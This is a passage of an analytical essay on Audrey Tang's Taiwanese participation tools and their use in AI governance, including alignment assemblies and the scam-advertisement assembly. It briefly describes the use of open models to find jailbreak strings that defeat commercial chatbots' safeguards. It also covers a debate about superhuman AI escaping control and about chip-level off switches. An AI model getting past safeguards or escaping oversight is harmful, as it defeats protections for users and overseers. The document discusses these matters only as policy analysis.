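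Tang also claimed that supporters of all three parties felt they had won something and that Taiwan was less polarised after the election than before. The result did give each party something. Lai Ching-te of the governing Democratic Progressive Party won the presidency with 40% of the vote, his party lost its majority in parliament, and the smallest of the three parties held the balance there. But any reduction in polarisation was short-lived. By May 2024 tens of thousands of people were protesting outside parliament against an opposition bill to expand its powers. In 2025 campaigners forced recall votes against 31 opposition legislators, all of whom kept their seats.

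### Persuasion that does not need to go viral

Tang argued that defenders can concentrate on the three or four stories that go viral each day, because people's attention is limited. Harris then asked what would happen if attackers made ten different deepfakes for ten political tribes. Tang accepted that AI also allows private, individual persuasion that doesn't depend on sharing. This is a serious gap in the plan, because Cofacts learns about a message only when someone reports it, and people who believe a message have little reason to report it.

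Raskin described the threat as a fake person who befriends someone online, sends selfies and holiday videos, and gradually changes their views. Tang answered that warnings would help here too, and that AI could introduce lonely people to real communities instead of imitating a friend. She gave no evidence that belonging to a community makes people harder to persuade.

AI can also persuade people without deceiving them. Experiments have found that a conversation with a chatbot can shift people's political opinions even when they know it is a chatbot. Tang's defences mostly target deception about who made a message or whether an event took place, so they offer little protection against a chatbot that is identified as one and argues well.

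### Should AI models be open?

Several of Tang's defences rely on models that anyone can download and adapt. The Center had recently devoted an episode to the dangers of releasing such models. Raskin argued that open models disproportionately harm democracies, whose open information systems are easier to flood. Harris added that people can use a small open model to learn how to break the safeguards of a large closed one. He compared this to studying a cat to learn how to let a lion out of its cage. Zou, Wang and colleagues had demonstrated a version of this in 2023 by using open models to find strings of text that also got past the safeguards of several commercial chatbots.

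Tang shared some of these worries. She had signed the 2023 statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction, but she also wanted to publicly praise Meta for Llama 2, an open model released that July. In the August conversation she said Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs should be able to study harms on models it controlled, because companies like OpenAI could not easily share what they saw. She argued that Meta would keep telling the public the risks were overblown if it had no positive part to play.

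Her rule for what to release came from the pandemic. A method for making medical masks at home protects people and has no obvious military use, so everyone should have it. A technology that resembles a lethal pathogen from a high-security laboratory needs regulation, drills and audits before release, and perhaps should never be released. Harris liked the rule and said he didn't think they disagreed.

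The rule works for easy cases, but a general AI model is neither a mask nor a pathogen because, as Harris noted, it can be used both to check rumours and to write them. Tang was adapting general models that run on a laptop, with 7 or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). She thought that adapting models this small would contribute little to the most dangerous research. She also described a safety margin in which developers stop and look for risks at about one-sixth of the capability they expect to cause harm.

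Model size has become a poor guide. By late 2026 the best open models were only some months behind the best closed ones, so a policy of opening models that are safely behind the frontier now covers very capable systems. Tang had also argued that users would switch to an updated model when someone found a flaw, as they do with an operating system. Users who want protection would switch, but an attacker can keep the old version because its developer can't recall it.

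Tang's strongest argument was that it was partly too late to make that choice. If only two or three companies could generate convincing images and text, they could mark or record everything their systems produced, and anyone could ask them whether an item was theirs. But small open models can already rephrase text or alter a picture until the mark disappears. Tang therefore wanted to verify senders, and the case for doing so holds whether or not governments restrict future models.

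### vTaiwan after 2018

Harris also raised the most damaging criticism of the Taiwanese model with Tang. By Harris's summary, Jason Hsu, the former legislator who had called vTaiwan a tiger without teeth, was now saying that it had not been used for a major decision since 2018. Legislators do not take it seriously because the government does not have to adopt its recommendations. Hsu sat with the opposition, but he had helped set up vTaiwan, so he is hard to dismiss as an enemy of the project.

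The volunteers' own count of cases barely grew between 2018 and 2023, which supports him. They say 80% of cases led to "decisive government action", but that would be about 21 of the first 26, nearly all from before the period Hsu was criticising. They may also have counted failures as successes, such as the bill on online alcohol sales that never became law.

Tang did not dispute the decline. She said that vTaiwan depended on weekly face-to-face meetings, which the pandemic interrupted, and that many of its core contributors had gone to work on projects like the mask map. This explains the decline from 2020 to 2022 but not in the two years before. Her better explanation was that Join became popular in 2017 and 2018. Civil servants considered it more legitimate than vTaiwan because each successful petition had at least 5,000 supporters, while vTaiwan's participants were self-selected.

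In her account, vTaiwan had trained a generation of officials and could now become a laboratory. With a grant from OpenAI, it was exploring how communities could set their own rules for AI "instead of asking legislators to pass laws". That research may be useful, but pursuing it amounts to conceding Hsu's point about vTaiwan's place in lawmaking.

Whether Join is an adequate successor depends on what happens to its petitions. When a petition concerns several ministries, specially trained officials can bring the ministries and petitioners together. Tang counted more than 100 successful meetings like this since Join began, or roughly one a month, but did not say how many had changed a policy.

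Petitions on Join had mixed results. Tang often cites a student's 2017 petition against disposable tableware, and in July 2019 the government banned plastic straws for customers eating in at many businesses. Also in 2017, thousands of people petitioned to move Taiwan's clocks an hour ahead of China's, and thousands more signed a counter-petition. Officials worked out the costs and left the clocks unchanged, but they gave a reasoned answer, which is all Join guarantees.

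Harris overstated this guarantee when he said that legislators "have to" respond to citizens' shared statements. Join's rule applies to ministries, and parliament can ignore it. In an earlier interview, Tang described hopes for a draft Digital Communication Act that would have given processes like vTaiwan constant state support, but parliament never passed it.

Beth Noveck, who directs the Governance Lab at New York University, told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that most projects of this kind do not bind governments and so struggle to win credibility with citizens. She nonetheless considered Taiwan's "far more institutionalized" than others. Tang can fairly say that public participation outlived vTaiwan's decline, but it became routine only in the form of petitions and meetings with officials. The process the Center uses as its main example, in which people find common ground through Polis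 and the government turns it into law, remained rare.

### Who takes part, and would it work in America?

Fegan asked what share of the population used vTaiwan, and whether older and disadvantaged people took part. Tang did not give a percentage. She said broadband was cheap everywhere in Taiwan, at about $15 a month, and that the government now sent survey invitations from the number 111 to thousands of randomly chosen phones. She felt good about how representative this was, although people with several phones were slightly more likely to be selected.

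This answer was about a different process. Random invitations are better than waiting for volunteers, but people still decide whether to reply to a text from the government, and those who do may have more free time or stronger opinions than those who ignore it. Organisers can correct for age or region, but less easily for interest in politics. When Fegan asked about children, Tang said that 6- or 12-year-olds might receive the message, and that they should have "disproportionately more voice" because they will live longer in the future. That is a defensible view of democracy, but it conflicts with aiming for a representative sample.

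Fegan also said she had trouble imagining this in the United States. Tang replied that Taiwan had been badly divided in 2014 too. She saw polarisation as a symptom of a lack of institutions that all sides trust. The g0v community had looked for support from primary school teachers, the national academy and a bulletin board run by university students. She advised Americans to find similar institutions and start locally.

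Party politics also helped. *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter of *Plurality* that Tang co-wrote, describes a swing of roughly ten percentage points towards one political camp in the 2014 and 2016 elections. The swing added to g0v's momentum and led to Tang's appointment as a minister. American reformers could copy the software and the meetings, but they would also need a government that wanted the results.

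Tang's advice on paper ballots may add less in the United States, where nearly all votes already leave a paper record. In 2020 Georgia counted about five million presidential ballots by hand and confirmed that Joe Biden had won, yet many of Donald Trump's supporters still believed the election had been stolen. A visible count can settle a dispute when the losing side will accept the evidence, as Taiwan's main parties did in 2024.

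Her advice to start locally has done better. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to propose and vote on ideas for the area's next 25 years. They cast more than a million votes and agreed widely on practical matters such as health care and traffic. They too had chosen to take part, and local officials were free to ignore the results.

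## 2023 to 2026: public deliberation on how AI should be governed

In 2023 Tang and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research nonprofit, applied Taiwan's methods to AI by introducing alignment assemblies, which are public deliberations on how AI should behave or who should govern it. The assemblies were meant to let ordinary people steer AI itself, whereas the Center's "upgrade plan", was about protecting democracies from AI. They were already in use when the Center recorded its January 2024 podcast, and Tang cited two early experiments to the Center as evidence that ordinary people could steer AI.

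### Public input at OpenAI and Anthropic

Tang started the assemblies in March 2023 with Saffron Huang, a former DeepMind researcher, and Divya Siddarth, formerly of Microsoft. In June they worked with OpenAI to consult 1,000 Americans. Tang said this assembly used All Our Ideas, a tool that shows people two statements and has them pick the one that matters more. Users have to choose between values such as honesty and harmlessness, both of which they could approve of on Polis.

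In *Conversation with Lawrence Lessig, Ching-Yi Liu and Isabel Hou*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang's summary was that participants wanted OpenAI to answer to its users, and that nobody wanted it to adjust one model for everyone without explanation. Tang also told Lessig, an American legal scholar, that the AI companies saw the assemblies partly as customer surveys with "an air of democratic legitimacy", which she admitted "may be a bit of an abuse of that word".

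vTaiwan's project was separate. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out "democratic inputs to AI", and vTaiwan took part with Chatham House, a British think tank. Their project, Recursive Public, tried to let participants set the agenda as well as answer questions. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it.

The Anthropic experiment produced a working model. Anthropic trains its AI, Claude, partly with a constitution, a written list of principles that a model uses to criticise draft answers and choose between them. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on such principles in Polis. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so the average participant voted on about 3% of the statements.

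The researchers removed unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and rewrote the most widely approved as principles. They left out statements about whether individual liberty or collective welfare should come first, which divided the two opinion groups. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

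The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, people rated them equally helpful and harmless, and they reflected similar political views. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The test includes questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, such as which of two people did something wrong, and measures how often the model relies on a stereotype to answer.

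Tang presented this to the Center as a clear win over the experts' version. On the day Anthropic published the results, she told Yasmin Green, who runs Google's Jigsaw unit, "The people's AI is much better", though she added that the two models were equally capable (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Conversation with Yasmin Green and Örkesh Dölet*). In the tests, the public's model did better only on bias and about the same on everything else. Anthropic's staff also edited the public's statements, so the experiment did not compare the public's unaided work with the experts'. It does show that developers can train a usable model on the public's principles without making it less capable.

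The companies later used some of this input but kept control of the decisions. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic's own staff wrote most of its much longer constitution of January 2026. OpenAI set up a "collective alignment" team in 2024. In August 2025 it compared the views of about 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed some passages. Participants in these exercises could not make either company follow a recommendation or explain why it had not, whereas petitioners on Join at least get an explanation.

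### The assembly on scam advertisements

A ministry backed Taiwan's own assembly. In early 2024, people in Taiwan who opened Facebook or YouTube kept seeing a deepfake of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, urging them to buy cryptocurrency or shares. When they clicked, the deepfake talked to them. Tang described the episode on Doom Debates, Liron Shapira's video series. She said that many victims lost money, but that people polled individually wanted the government to avoid censorship.

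In March 2024 Tang's ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to ask what the country should do. Thousands of people volunteered, and the organisers chose 447 who, according to Tang, statistically matched the population. The organisers put them in online rooms of about ten people. Tang has given the number of rooms as both 44 and 45.

Each room had an AI facilitator, which Tang compared to a "chess clock with manners". It displayed a transcript, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. Language models then combined the ideas from all the rooms into a report. This usually takes days, but the organisers had the report the same day, according to Tang's account on archive.tw.

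An idea advanced from a room only if all ten people there could live with it. If 80% of the population would accept a proposal and nobody changes their mind, the chance that ten random people all accept it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it would pass in roughly five of 45 rooms. If only half the population would accept it, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and it would probably pass in none. The rule therefore removes divisive ideas unless the discussion wins people over. Tang says the discussion did win people over, as those who arrived with a flat yes or no left with a conditional "maybe".

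Two proposals show the kind of idea that passed:

- **Labels.** Platforms would mark every advertisement as a probable scam, like a health warning on cigarettes, until someone vouched for it with a digital signature.
- **Slower connections.** If a platform ignored the rules, the government would slow traffic to its videos by a further 1% each day.

Tang says that at least 85% of participants agreed with the core package and the rest could live with it. Participants in each room had already filtered out anything that even one person strongly opposed, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. The sample was better than vTaiwan's, but it was not fully random because people chose whether to reply.

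### What the assembly changed

According to Tang, the government had drafted a law by May 2024, and parliament passed it in July. The law, called the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, requires large advertising platforms to verify advertisers, disclose who paid for an advertisement and remove fraudulent ones. A platform that breaks the rules can share liability for a victim's losses.

Some of these ideas predated the assembly. In her 2023 conversation with Lessig, Tang said a law already in force made Meta liable for a victim's full loss if it ignored a warning about a deepfaked investment advertisement. She said Meta had "suddenly" become much more responsible as a result. She also told Lessig that she wanted public figures to publish lists of their genuine accounts, which drew on the same idea as the 111 number, trusting only verified senders. The law also covers banks, telecoms companies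 and criminal sentences, which have little to do with the two proposals.

The fake Huang advertisements of 2024 suggest that the earlier law was not enough. It applied only after someone reported an advertisement, by which time people might already have lost money. Verification, probably the most important change, stops anonymous scammers before their advertisements run. The assembly gave Tang evidence that people who disliked censorship would accept verification, though it did not invent the idea. She says she told legislators that the measures were "the people's ideas, not my idea". The assembly probably influenced the choice of measures and helped the bill pass quickly, but the government would very likely have passed some law against online fraud without it.

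Tang told Shapira that throughout 2025 there were "no deepfake ads anymore" on Facebook or YouTube in Taiwan. This probably exaggerates a real improvement. Reuters reported in December 2025, citing Meta's internal documents, that scam advertisements in Taiwan had fallen sharply after Meta began verifying advertisers there. But the ministry had fined Meta in May 2025 over Facebook advertisements that did not disclose who was behind them, so compliance was incomplete. Reuters also found that when Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, its system showed their advertisements more often to people elsewhere, so the law protected Taiwan partly by shifting those advertisements to other countries.

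### Harris's "self-improving governance"

In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Chris Williamson, Harris presented the Taiwanese example as a model for governing AI. AI companies hope to build systems that improve themselves, and he wanted "self-improving governance" instead, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026). Governments would use technology to find unexpected agreement among citizens, and they would use AI to identify outdated laws. He said Tang had "pioneered what that would look like".

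Harris also promised a national dialogue on AI "in the next few months", in which people would propose ideas for governing AI and vote on those of others. He asked Williamson to imagine a web page showing that 600,000 people had voted and that 96% of them, across many countries, wanted international limits. Both numbers were hypothetical, because the dialogue had not opened.

Harris did not say who would run it or how they would recruit participants, and it is unclear whether it has opened since. Recruitment matters more than the number of participants. If 600,000 people come to a website because they saw a film or podcast about the dangers of AI, 96% agreement among them is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. The 447 people in Taiwan's assembly are better evidence of public opinion.

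Harris wanted the dialogue to create "transparent common knowledge" and let a movement "see itself". Many people may support limits on AI without knowing that others do too, and a large public vote could encourage them to speak up. But he already had a result in mind when he described the dialogue. A deliberation must be able to produce an answer its organisers dislike, as the Uber consultation did when its participants failed to agree on the government's main question.

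An open vote that matters will also attract organised campaigns. During an earlier vTaiwan consultation on Airbnb, the company emailed its members in Taiwan and asked them to support it on Polis. Tang told Green that this isn't worthwhile, because extra people who vote alike add to one group's numbers without winning over the other groups. Polis's scoring method therefore protects well against campaigns to push a statement through, but less well against campaigns to block one. If 40 people all reject a statement and Polis treats them as a separate group, their estimated support is 1/42, or about 2%, and the statement's consensus score can't exceed that.

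Other organisations have held deliberations on AI in the United States with more careful recruitment or closer links to government. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss proposals in Colorado's law on automated decisions. The lab compared them with control groups that did not deliberate, which helps to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news. A month later an industry forum consulted 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Companies including Meta and Cohere took part.

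California comes closest to Taiwan's model. In 2026 the state's Engaged California programme asked people how AI was affecting their jobs and planned a live deliberation for the summer. Tang said a bill in the state legislature would make the programme permanent, so it would no longer depend on one governor.

### The Center's own proposals

The Center's policy work gives public deliberation much less space than Harris did in the interview. In 2025 it supported the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would let people sue AI developers over harmful products much as they can sue other manufacturers. The Center's *Here’s Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future* describes its 2026 programme, the AI Roadmap, which has seven principles to put into practice through norms, laws and product design. The principles include safety testing before release, a legal duty of care, a ban on designing AI to seem human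 and internationally agreed limits.

The seventh principle comes closest to Tang's work. It holds that AI's future "must be decided by all of us", not by a handful of companies or governments. But the summary on the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* page mentions no assembly, no random selection and no duty on officials to respond. It invites readers to join the Human Movement, a campaign the Center promoted alongside the documentary "The AI Doc" in March 2026. The Center's *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday* asks people to see the film, discuss it and "add your voice" to a global demand for more humane AI. Its *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms* advises candidates to talk about AI and cites polls showing support for safety testing.

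These are ordinary campaign methods, and they may well work better in America than an assembly that Congress can ignore. But campaigns recruit people who support a position instead of asking people what the position should be, as a Taiwanese-style process does. Polls can't fill this gap because, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, they give only broad indications of how the public would judge particular proposals.

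### Civic AI and the limits of agreement

Tang now proposes "Civic AI", in which communities adapt, inspect and run many smaller AI systems instead of relying on a few large ones. She compares this to the arrival of personal computers, which ended people's dependence on terminals connected to someone else's mainframe. She and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI have set out six principles called the "6-Pack of Care". Under these principles, AI systems and the people who run them should listen, keep promises, let others check both the process and the results, look for solutions that benefit everyone, and stay as local as possible.

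Her working example is Taiwan's system for detecting scam advertisements. People report new kinds of scam on a public website, and an AI system learns to recognise repeats and handle them at machine speed. It emails the celebrity in the advertisement to ask whether the deepfake is authorised, and if it is not, the advertisement is removed automatically.

Tang also wants users to be able to move their data and history between AI services, as phone customers keep their numbers when they change networks. Companies would then have to keep satisfying users who could easily leave. She pointed to a Utah law, due to take effect in July 2026, that requires social networks to let users move their contacts and conversations elsewhere.

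Shapira liked most of this but thought it missed the main danger. In the January 2026 Doom Debates episode, he argued that even if every social media company adopted Tang's principles, which he considered unlikely, some AI company would still sell systems that pursue whatever goal the buyer sets. A model adapted to a community does not restrain a laboratory that never agreed to the community's rules.

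Tang answered by citing the Montreal Protocol on ozone, as she had when Fegan asked about TSMC. The protocol set deadlines for refrigerator makers instead of waiting for them to act voluntarily. Laws could similarly require AI that people can inspect. This is her best reply on competition because it doesn't depend on goodwill. But it relies on governments to enforce the rules, and an agreement between countries would need to cover every serious competitor.

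Shapira also objected that AI could advance too quickly for communities to notice and correct mistakes. He described an AI that designs its successor, which designs the next, until a week produces more progress than the previous few years. Tang accepted that this could happen, but replied that Taiwan had started preparing for the next epidemic the day after SARS, without knowing when it would come, and that societies which learn to control small fires cope better with large ones. Dealing with scams and manipulation gives people practice in agreeing on limits, a skill they may need for an international treaty.

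Shapira did not think smaller AI disasters would give enough warning of a larger one. He said the United States had still not prepared properly for another pandemic five years after COVID began. SARS and COVID also left survivors who could learn from them, whereas a superhuman AI system that escaped control might not.

Tang replied that the transformer, the design behind today's leading models, is too opaque to steer, and that developers should switch to designs people can see into, such as newer relatives of the recurrent networks that came before it. Such a switch would help if it worked, but researchers never fully understood how large recurrent networks reached their answers either, and a community that can see a dangerous plan inside a model still needs the power to stop it. Tang also relied on a Google DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, which suggests that general intelligence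 may emerge from many interacting agents. If so, rules for many small systems would matter a great deal. But the paper presents this route as a neglected possibility and does not rule out a single powerful model.

The clearest practical disagreement was about an off switch. Shapira wanted the leading AI countries to build one into the chips in case they need to shut everything down together. Tang called a similar plan for refrigerators defensible but not probable, because no society gives up refrigeration once it has it, and said it was better to develop the safer alternative first. Shapira replied that the world had decades to act on the ozone layer, while many AI experts expect the danger within five years. Tang said the shorter timeline did not change the trade-off. This was her weakest answer, since developing an alternative first makes sense only if there is time to finish it. She conceded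 that if humanity refuses to change course, "we're certainly doomed".

Harris is closer to Shapira here than his praise for Tang might suggest. He told Williamson that limits had to come "from outside and above the companies", and compared the task to building the system of satellites, seismic sensors and inspections that monitors nuclear weapons. On this view, public agreement gives governments a reason to negotiate, while inspectors and chip controls enforce the limits.

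Some of Tang's allies also worry about time. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, argued with Sorota and Tang in Fortune for giving randomly chosen citizens a role in governing AI (Landemore, Sorota and Tang 2023). In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she still considers a global citizens' assembly the right approach if there are a few years to spare, but warns that "we may not have that much time". In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues that an assembly independent of governments and AI companies could slow the most dangerous development. Independence would make the assembly's verdict more credible, but governments would still have to enforce it.
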